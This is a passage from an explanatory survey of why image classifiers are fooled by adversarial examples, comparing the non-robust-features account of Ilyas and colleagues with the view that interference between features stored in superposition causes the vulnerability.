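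An attacker who can change the cues by a total of 0.04 can give a typical cat the faint cue of a typical dog, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 9%. A classifier that used only the strong cue would still be right 83% of the time. But the faint cue is useful, since ignoring it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost 15 percentage points. Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on such cues, which could explain why the adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's survey were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

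### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by training a network on images that all seemed to have the wrong label. To make these images, they started with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They picked a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until the ResNet-50 assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. An image that still looked like a cat might now have the label "deer". If the attack spread the changes evenly, each value would shift by about two brightness steps.

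They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. If the changes had exploited only a quirk of the first network, the new one should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The researchers chose the targets in two ways. In one version they picked them at random, so an image's new label had no relation to what a person sees in it. In the other they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so all cats were labeled as deer and all dogs as frogs. The second version is harder because a network that learns what cats look like to people will call an ordinary cat a deer.

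| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracy quoted for this experiment ranges from 44% to 88%, depending on the dataset and how the researchers chose the targets. Restricted ImageNet sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

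The 43.7% is the strongest evidence, because relying on the visible cues would have led the network to wrong answers. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network by the shifted labels, which count "deer" as the right answer for a cat. It got 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on what people see. When they made the training images by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, a network trained on those images scored 5.8% by the correct labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones. An adversarially trained network makes little use of fragile patterns, so attacking it adds few of them to the images, and the new network learned the visible cues.

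Networks trained on the relabelled images also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, with accuracies of 55% for random targets and 44% for shifted labels. But a network that relied on a shortcut, such as using grass to recognise cows, could also do well on this test.

Shared patterns would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

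### Training on images without the fragile patterns

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it was made to match. The new images should contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses, while any other features come from the starting image and are unrelated to the label. For comparison, they made a second set in the same way with an ordinary network.

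The budgets in this table limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes, instead of the largest single change.

| Training method and images | Unaltered test images | Attack with budget 0.25 | Attack with budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
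| Ordinary training, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the training images was therefore enough to make an ordinarily trained network fairly resistant to attack. Later tests found less resistance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger set of attacks and found a robust accuracy of only about 12% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found 2.0% with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

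Crawford and colleagues think the fragile patterns came back. A robust feature may itself consist of many small patterns, which a network trained on the matched images can rely on. The experiment thus shows that the choice of training images affects how easily a network can be fooled, but not that anyone can cleanly separate robust features from fragile ones.

### Visible cues in the relabelled images

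In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses to the paper that *Distill* published in August 2019, Goh (2019) suggested that the attack might also slightly strengthen the visible cues. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Giving the images random labels removes any link between the feature and the label. But the attack then raises the feature slightly in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in every image labelled "dog". A new network could learn from this small difference what cats ordinarily look like.

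Goh tested this with only ten simple features that provably resist small changes. A classifier trained on these features in the random-target images got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. One trained on the images with shifted labels got 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for random targets on CIFAR-10, so visible cues may account for more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. Tests with more complex features might find further leakage.

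In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had included the shifted labels partly to deal with this problem. With those labels, any trace of the visible cues favours the wrong answer. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%.

### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. An ordinary attack may add real signs of the target class. For example, it might tint a picture of a dog blue so that a network classifies it as an aeroplane, because aeroplanes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran's attack had to fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the correct answer. It could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range.

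| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Network trained on the relabelled images: accuracy by correct labels | The same network: accuracy by shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the network they were made for almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes. The top row also qualifies the original finding, because in this repeat of the experiment, with a smaller network and a different kind of budget, the network relied more on the visible cues than on the faint patterns. Which of the two a network relies on more seems to depend on the details of the attack.

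Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slightly noisy pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and resist changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet was robust after one pass through the training images, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The images contained no fragile pattern to learn, so this weakness came from overfitting.

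Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing the bugs in a network will not make it robust if it also relies on fragile patterns that predict the label.

Crawford and colleagues have since measured how common each kind is. They trained four copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and checked whether each successful adversarial example also changed the copies' output. They counted examples that barely did so as bugs peculiar to the attacked network. Bugs made up 64.3% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs thus seem to need smaller changes, while attacks with larger budgets mostly alter patterns that the copies also use. However, the copies have the same design and training images, so this method would also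 count a weakness common to all of them as a feature.

The same researchers tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. It lowered the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about 0.013 of the brightness range, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. The patterns were as fragile as before even with many of the bugs removed, which supports the reply by Engstrom and colleagues. The result doesn't show where the bugs come from, but superposition is one possible source.

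Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, one can define a fragile one that gives the same values on all real images and differs only on altered ones, so every collection of images has non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition is too loose, since it even covers a robust feature with useless, fragile noise added. But they point out that an attack on such a feature would change only the noise, so a network trained on the shifted labels would learn to call cats deer. Reaching 43.7% accuracy therefore requires fragile patterns that are useful in themselves.

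### Networks trained without labels

Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used the matching method described above to make images containing the features of an ordinary classifier, then trained networks on those images in three ways that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to produce similar internal activity for two altered copies of the same photograph. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's features to see how much the network had learned about the classes.

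Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images, then took the lowest ratio among these three methods and ordinary training with labels. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.307 with the non-robust features and 0.791 with the robust ones. They conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to training with labels, and compare these patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that a network learns to associate it with a class.

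The comparison fails in one respect, because a backdoor works only on images to which someone has added the mark. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on unaltered photographs, so the patterns must already be there. Li and colleagues did show that these patterns are of little use to a network unless it is trained to predict labels. People learn to see mostly without labels, which might partly explain why they don't notice the patterns.

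Training without labels doesn't make a network robust either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven ImageNet networks that had learned their features without labels. These networks lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy, compared with 55% for one trained with labels. Networks trained without labels may have fragile features of their own, since Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they have the same design.

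### Medical images and misleading detail

The relabelling experiment also works on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five collections of small images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images correctly classified 59% of ordinary tissue images (11% by guessing) and 82% of chest X-rays in a pneumonia test (50% by guessing). The researchers used random targets, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

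They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds on the original images and on copies with blur, noise, altered contrast and other distortions.

| Images | Ordinary network: original / distorted | Adversarially trained network: original / distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope | 88.6% / 24.9% | 76.1% / 45.8% |
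| Retinal scans | 82.9% / 27.7% | 72.6% / 60.9% |

The ordinary networks did better on the original images but much worse on the distorted ones. After distortion, the adversarially trained network did best on four of the five collections, all but the pneumonia X-rays. The faint patterns therefore seem to be real but to depend on how the image was made, much like the shortcuts in the previous section. Training the ordinary networks on distorted images might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not do this.

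Faint patterns may also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone classified 10.0% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network alone classified 4.3% correctly. When the researchers removed fine detail from that 4.3%, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of those photographs correctly. They conclude that the detail had been interfering with the network's recognition of the object.

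But they had selected these photographs because the ordinary network got them wrong and a similar network got them right. Many were probably borderline cases, where almost any small alteration might change the network's answer. Another of their results fits this explanation. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group but added nearly as many others.

Zhang and colleagues also transferred the fine detail from these photographs to ones that both networks had classified correctly. The network gave the new images the original wrong label only 0.17% of the time. If the detail is a pattern that the network associates with some class, the association depends heavily on the rest of the image.

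### Faithful explanations and meaningful ones

If networks use patterns that people can't see, their decisions are harder to explain. One common explanation is a heat map showing how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer. For ordinary networks, these maps often look like noise, and researchers have developed ways to make them easier to read, for example by smoothing them. Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides features the network uses. They argue that an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

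Mouton and colleagues compare heat maps from two networks that identified a kidney in a CT scan. The adversarially trained network's map concentrates on anatomy relevant to the kidney and changes little after an attack. The ordinary network's map looks almost like noise and changes markedly. Smoothing the ordinary network's map might reassure a doctor, but it would misrepresent how that network identified the kidney. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that getting understandable explanations requires changing how the network is trained, not just working on the explanations.

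This assumes that the patterns mean nothing to people, which may be too strong. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur alongside recognisable ones. If so, a faithful explanation could describe a faint pattern by the visible thing it accompanies, such as the edge of an ear. The paper also allows that some fragile features may have no such link and respond instead to accidents of the image collection. Those would be harder to explain, though someone who traced one to a particular scanner would understand it without being able to see the pattern.

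### Recorded race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists know of no sign in these images that would let them do the same. This is the best-known case of a network finding something experts can't see, and it is especially surprising because race is an imprecise category.

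The networks' success means that the images contain information related to recorded race, but not that the information is anatomical. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. Age and sex are known to affect the heart's structure, and networks predicted both accurately, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and their performance on race did not carry over well between hospitals. The experiments suggest that the networks were detecting other characteristics that happened to be more common in some groups of patients.

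Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that programs can learn to predict patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, such as pulse and blood pressure. Recorded race is evidently related to many things that hospitals measure, so a network could predict it from an X-ray in several ways.

These studies support only part of the argument by Ilyas and colleagues. They show that experts can miss a pattern that predicts something about new patients, but not that the pattern is fragile. A pattern that radiologists have never noticed might still be predictive under an adversarial attack.

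### Useful artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that networks may detect features that are useful for prediction but that people cannot understand. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner asks whether such features belong to the world or are artefacts, meaning by-products of how the networks process images.

An artefact can still be useful. The bright spots of a lens flare come from light scattering inside the camera. They aren't objects in the sky, but they indicate where the sun is. Similarly, a pattern might reliably predict "crocodile" without being a property of crocodiles. The relabelling experiment tests only whether the pattern predicts the label, so it can't settle whether the pattern is an artefact or a property of crocodiles.

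*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, alludes in its title to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", which roughly means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet we expect emeralds examined after that date to be green. It's hard to justify this expectation without relying on our sense that green is the more natural category. Ilyas and colleagues raise a similar problem for image classification, since a network has no such sense unless its design or training supplies one.

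Experiments can partly answer Buckner's question. In the relabelling experiment, networks of several different designs learned from the patterns, which they shouldn't have been able to do if the patterns were artefacts of a single network. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the patterns may still be artefacts of training with labels. A pattern could also come from the camera or the image file, in which case it should disappear when someone photographs the same objects with different equipment. A hospital could safely use such a pattern only while it kept the same scanners and settings.

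## The view that a network's concepts are sound but interfere with one another

The artefacts that Buckner describes could come from the way a network stores its concepts. Suppose one direction in a layer's activity responds to bananas and another to crocodiles, each for much the same photographs that a person would pick out. If these directions partly overlap with each other and with hundreds more, activity along the others can activate the crocodile direction. The network would then label a banana a crocodile even though it has a reasonable concept of both.

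This explanation comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered preliminary evidence for it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that interference between concepts may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

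### How features overlap

Both papers treat a layer's activity as a sum of features. Gorton and Lewis write it as

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b,

where h lists the activity of every neuron in the layer, fᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, aᵢ is how strongly the image activates that feature, and b is a constant. To read off feature j, the next layer can multiply each number in h by the matching number in fⱼ and add up the results. If every direction has length 1, and leaving b aside, this gives

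aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ × (fᵢ · fⱼ).

The overlap between two features, fᵢ · fⱼ, is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The next layer needs only aⱼ, and the rest is interference, which makes feature j look more or less active than it is.

A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than that, so some of them must overlap. But the overlaps can be small, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles.

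Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, using small networks and invented data in which they knew every feature. Each input was a list of n features, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction for one feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network stored only as many features as it had dimensions when every feature was always active, but it stored more when the features were usually inactive.

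In one case the researchers gave a network five equally important features and two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81, so activating one feature produces false readings for the other four. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative value of b reduces the positive ones. If the features are independent, two or more are active together only 2.3% of the time, so interference from several at once is rare. Training minimises the average error, which such rare combinations hardly affect, but an attacker can search for them.

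### How an attack could use the overlaps

Suppose that a network's crocodile feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 50 unrelated features, which puts each of them at an angle of about 87 degrees to it. Suppose also that b makes the crocodile feature ignore any input below 0.2. An ordinary photograph might activate two of the 50 at full strength, which adds

2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.10

to the crocodile reading. This is below 0.2, so nothing happens. Now an attacker alters the photograph so that all 50 features have a strength of only 0.1. That adds

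50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25,

and the crocodile feature comes on, although nothing in the picture resembles a crocodile. The attacker's change is also the smaller of the two by the usual measure of distance. The square root of the sum of squares is 0.71 for the 50 faint features and 1.41 for the two strong ones.

The arithmetic is like that of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that the sum runs over features instead of pixels, and each feature may be sensible. Gorton and Lewis point out that the damage can also build up from layer to layer, since features that activate falsely in one layer become inputs to the next, which has its own overlaps. They think the changes look like static to people because an attack nudges many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target, so the result has no recognisable subject.

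### Interventions on toy networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, which they print as

‖W‖² / n,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Each feature that the network stores adds about 1 to this sum, and each one that it drops adds about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. But n is their symbol for the 100 features in the data. Dividing by n would give the share of features stored, which can hardly exceed 1, whereas they take a value above 1 as the sign of superposition. The divisor should be m, the 20 dimensions, and the printed formula is probably a slip. Elhage and colleagues use m in their version, which is the same ratio upside down. With m, a network that stored all 100 features would score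 about 5.

Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, as expected. They then attacked each network with changes a tenth as large as the average input, and compared the resulting errors with those of a network that had no superposition. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable.

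The networks' vulnerability dipped where they arranged their features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. This fits the explanation, because a feature in such a pair overlaps only with its partner, and negatively, so an attacker has no small positive overlaps to add up. A weakness of the experiment is that changing how often features appear also changes the data on which the networks are attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with more superposition look safer, because there are fewer ways to attack when fewer features are active.

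They also tested the reverse effect by training new networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on the same data. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some of the new networks resisted attacks better than their number of features would predict, so robustness seems to depend on which features overlap as well as on how many features there are.

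In these experiments, the attacker changes the features directly and tries to make the network's reconstruction worse. Someone attacking an image classifier can change only the pixels and has to produce a wrong label. It may not be possible to alter pixels so that 50 chosen features all rise slightly and nothing else changes. The toy networks therefore show that interference can make a network vulnerable, but not how much of the vulnerability in real image classifiers it causes.

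### Looking for superposition in ResNet-18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. It computes a strength zᵢ for each candidate feature, usually several times as many as the layer has neurons, and then rebuilds the layer's activity as

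h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

where each dᵢ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − h′‖² + λ × (the sum of all the strengths).

The first part penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Another version, TopK, keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Neither version tests whether the features mean what researchers say they mean.

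Gorton and Lewis trained TopK autoencoders on four versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally on ImageNet and three trained adversarially with increasingly large perturbation budgets. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that stores more features should be harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of them.

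They could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training may make a network stop using faint patterns in the image, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. The network would then have fewer features to store, and so less superposition, even if overlap between features had not caused its vulnerability.

Another test compared the average number of the autoencoders' features that were active on ordinary and attacked images. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps.

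| Part of ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The repeated attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, while the one-step attack barely changed that number. One would expect this if a strong attack works by activating many features slightly. It could also happen because the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images and need more features to describe anything unusual. Testing random noise of the same strength would help separate the two explanations.

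Gorton and Lewis admit a larger gap in their evidence. They can change a real network's robustness and measure the effect on superposition, but they cannot change superposition directly to test whether robustness changes as a result. They therefore conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and leave open how much it contributes.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

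If attacks exploit interference, it should be possible to predict them from how the features are arranged. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests this first on an artificial task. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. The network has to pass k classes through m dimensions.

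The best way to push such a network from class s to class t is to change each input in proportion to

v · (w_t − w_s),

where v is the direction that represents the input inside the network, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the two classes. An input that belongs to neither class can still help the attacker if its direction happens to overlap with the difference between them. When the researchers ran projected gradient descent, the changes it found lined up closely with this formula. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell as they added classes.

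The same reasoning predicts when an attack will transfer to another network. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same weaknesses. The researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent of one another, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs from certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

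They then tested vision transformers, narrowed just before the output so that all the class scores depended on m numbers. They attacked images with a budget of 2/255 and recorded how each attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The last column gives the correlation between these side effects and those predicted from the overlaps.

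| Dimensions before the output (CIFAR-10, ten classes) | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The high correlation in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because when two numbers determine all ten scores, the weights largely fix how any push towards "car" changes the other scores. With ten dimensions, which are enough to keep the classes apart, the overlaps predict very little.

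Ordinary networks are closer to the bottom row. When the researchers trained a transformer without narrowing it, using only a weak penalty on large weights, its activity before the output varied mainly along 29 dimensions and the correlation was 0.14. A stronger penalty reduced the dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation to 0.79. Since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are very easy to fool, overlaps between the ten class directions cannot be the main reason for their vulnerability. Overlaps among the many features in earlier layers might be, but the experiments deal mostly with the classes, whose directions are known. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary, and may matter most in networks with limited room to represent features.

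In these transformers, classes with similar meanings, such as "cat" and "dog", also overlapped more, and the overlaps were similar in networks trained from different starting weights. Part of what the paper measures as interference may therefore be real resemblance between classes, which can also lead a person to mistake a distorted cat for a dog.

### Adversarial training can add features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training often leaves a network with more overlapping features. If such features make a network vulnerable, one might expect adversarial training to reduce their number.

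They count features by first training a sparse autoencoder on a layer and working out each feature's share of the total activity, pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is 2.6, because less active features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount.

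Bereska and colleagues then gave networks of different sizes adversarial training on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The number of features rose on tasks with two classes, in some cases to twice that of the ordinary network, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. It fell further for the clothing pictures, which are harder to classify than the digits. Making the network larger had the opposite effect from making the task harder. Single-layer networks with only eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

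In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the deepest layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to give some up. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in the same network design, since they used ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. The pattern has exceptions. On tasks with three classes, mild adversarial training often raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it, which Bereska and colleagues cannot explain.

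The result rules out the simple prediction that robust networks always have fewer features, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes adversarial examples. Bereska and colleagues report changes in the number of features relative to an ordinary network, and a layer with spare neurons can double its features without making any of them overlap. Even in a crowded layer, the measure doesn't show which features overlap, which Gorton and Lewis suspect also matters. The counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only to compare networks measured the same way.

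### Single neurons are cleaner than researchers thought

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network has too few neurons to give each concept its own, it would make sense for concepts that rarely appear together to share one. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that such neurons are much less common than researchers had believed.

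In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to find the early examples. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, but with later improvements to its design, and could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined cars with something unrelated.

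Cammarata also looked at Qwen3-32B, a language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts.

In a November study from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in language models add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron, for example, fires for two inputs with little in common, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

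These are different standards, so the two studies' percentages do not measure the same thing, though both studies agree that the mixtures are mostly not arbitrary. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a neuron can pass one test for having a single meaning and fail another. The "John" neuron would seem to have no single meaning to anyone who only checked which texts activate it.

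Only Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 bears directly on image classifiers. If it is right, the best-known evidence for superposition in a vision network came from a flaw in one old design. There is also some evidence against using single neurons to explain vision networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, such explanations were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. But principal components are at right angles to one another and never outnumber the neurons, so AlexNet's concepts could be spread over many neurons without overlapping. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things even if the network has no more features than dimensions.

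A readable neuron doesn't rule out interference either. In the worked example, the crocodile feature overlaps by only 0.05 with each of the others. If that feature were a single neuron, every image that activated it strongly would show a crocodile, and a researcher would call the neuron clean. Interference would show in the weak responses. Cammarata looked at some weak responses in language models and found that they mostly concern related things, like steam engines for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. This is evidence against large amounts of arbitrary mixing, but many small overlaps are enough for an attack.

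The overlaps may also lie outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, but not in the neurons that do much of the computing. The residual stream has a greater need for compression, and Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. ResNets have a similar running total, and Gorton and Lewis took the activity for their autoencoders from it. Lewis, who also works at Goodfire, later co-wrote the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), so at least one researcher has published evidence on both sides.

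Even if we understand each neuron, a network may still be hard to follow when its predictions depend on many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) studied 23 language models and found that larger models could make nearly the same predictions with a smaller share of their neurons, but that this smaller share still contained more neurons. For each piece of text, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

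### Where the two views make different predictions

Ilyas and colleagues think an attack adds something typical of the wrong class, even if people cannot see it. If interference is the cause, the attack may add only traces of unrelated features. A new network that learned from the altered images to associate 50 irrelevant features with the label "deer" should be no better at recognising real deer. Yet in the relabelling experiment, the new networks did recognise real deer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they do not test whether a new network could learn the correct classes from these combinations.

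Interference more easily explains Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which hardly ever transferred and from which a new network learned nothing. In the ICML paper's artificial task, too, networks could learn the same classes but share almost none of their weaknesses. The two views nearly agree where the overlaps reflect the data. If networks place "cat" near "dog" because the photographs share real patterns, an attack that exploits the overlap also exploits those patterns.

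The views also disagree about what would make a network robust. If its features interfere because it lacks room for them, a wider network could keep them apart and resist attacks with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. If the network instead relies on a fragile pattern because that pattern predicts the label, extra room would not help. In the earlier example of a classifier with one strong cue and one faint cue, the two features do not overlap, but a small change still defeats the classifier. The ICML paper's artificial task has no faint patterns in its data, and many attacks still succeed. Either cause is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, and a real network may well suffer from both.

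If the network's features interfere with one another, a person trying to explain the network could learn what each feature stands for in familiar terms, but would also need to know which features interfere with which others. If the network instead relies on real patterns that people can't see, some of its features would have no familiar name.

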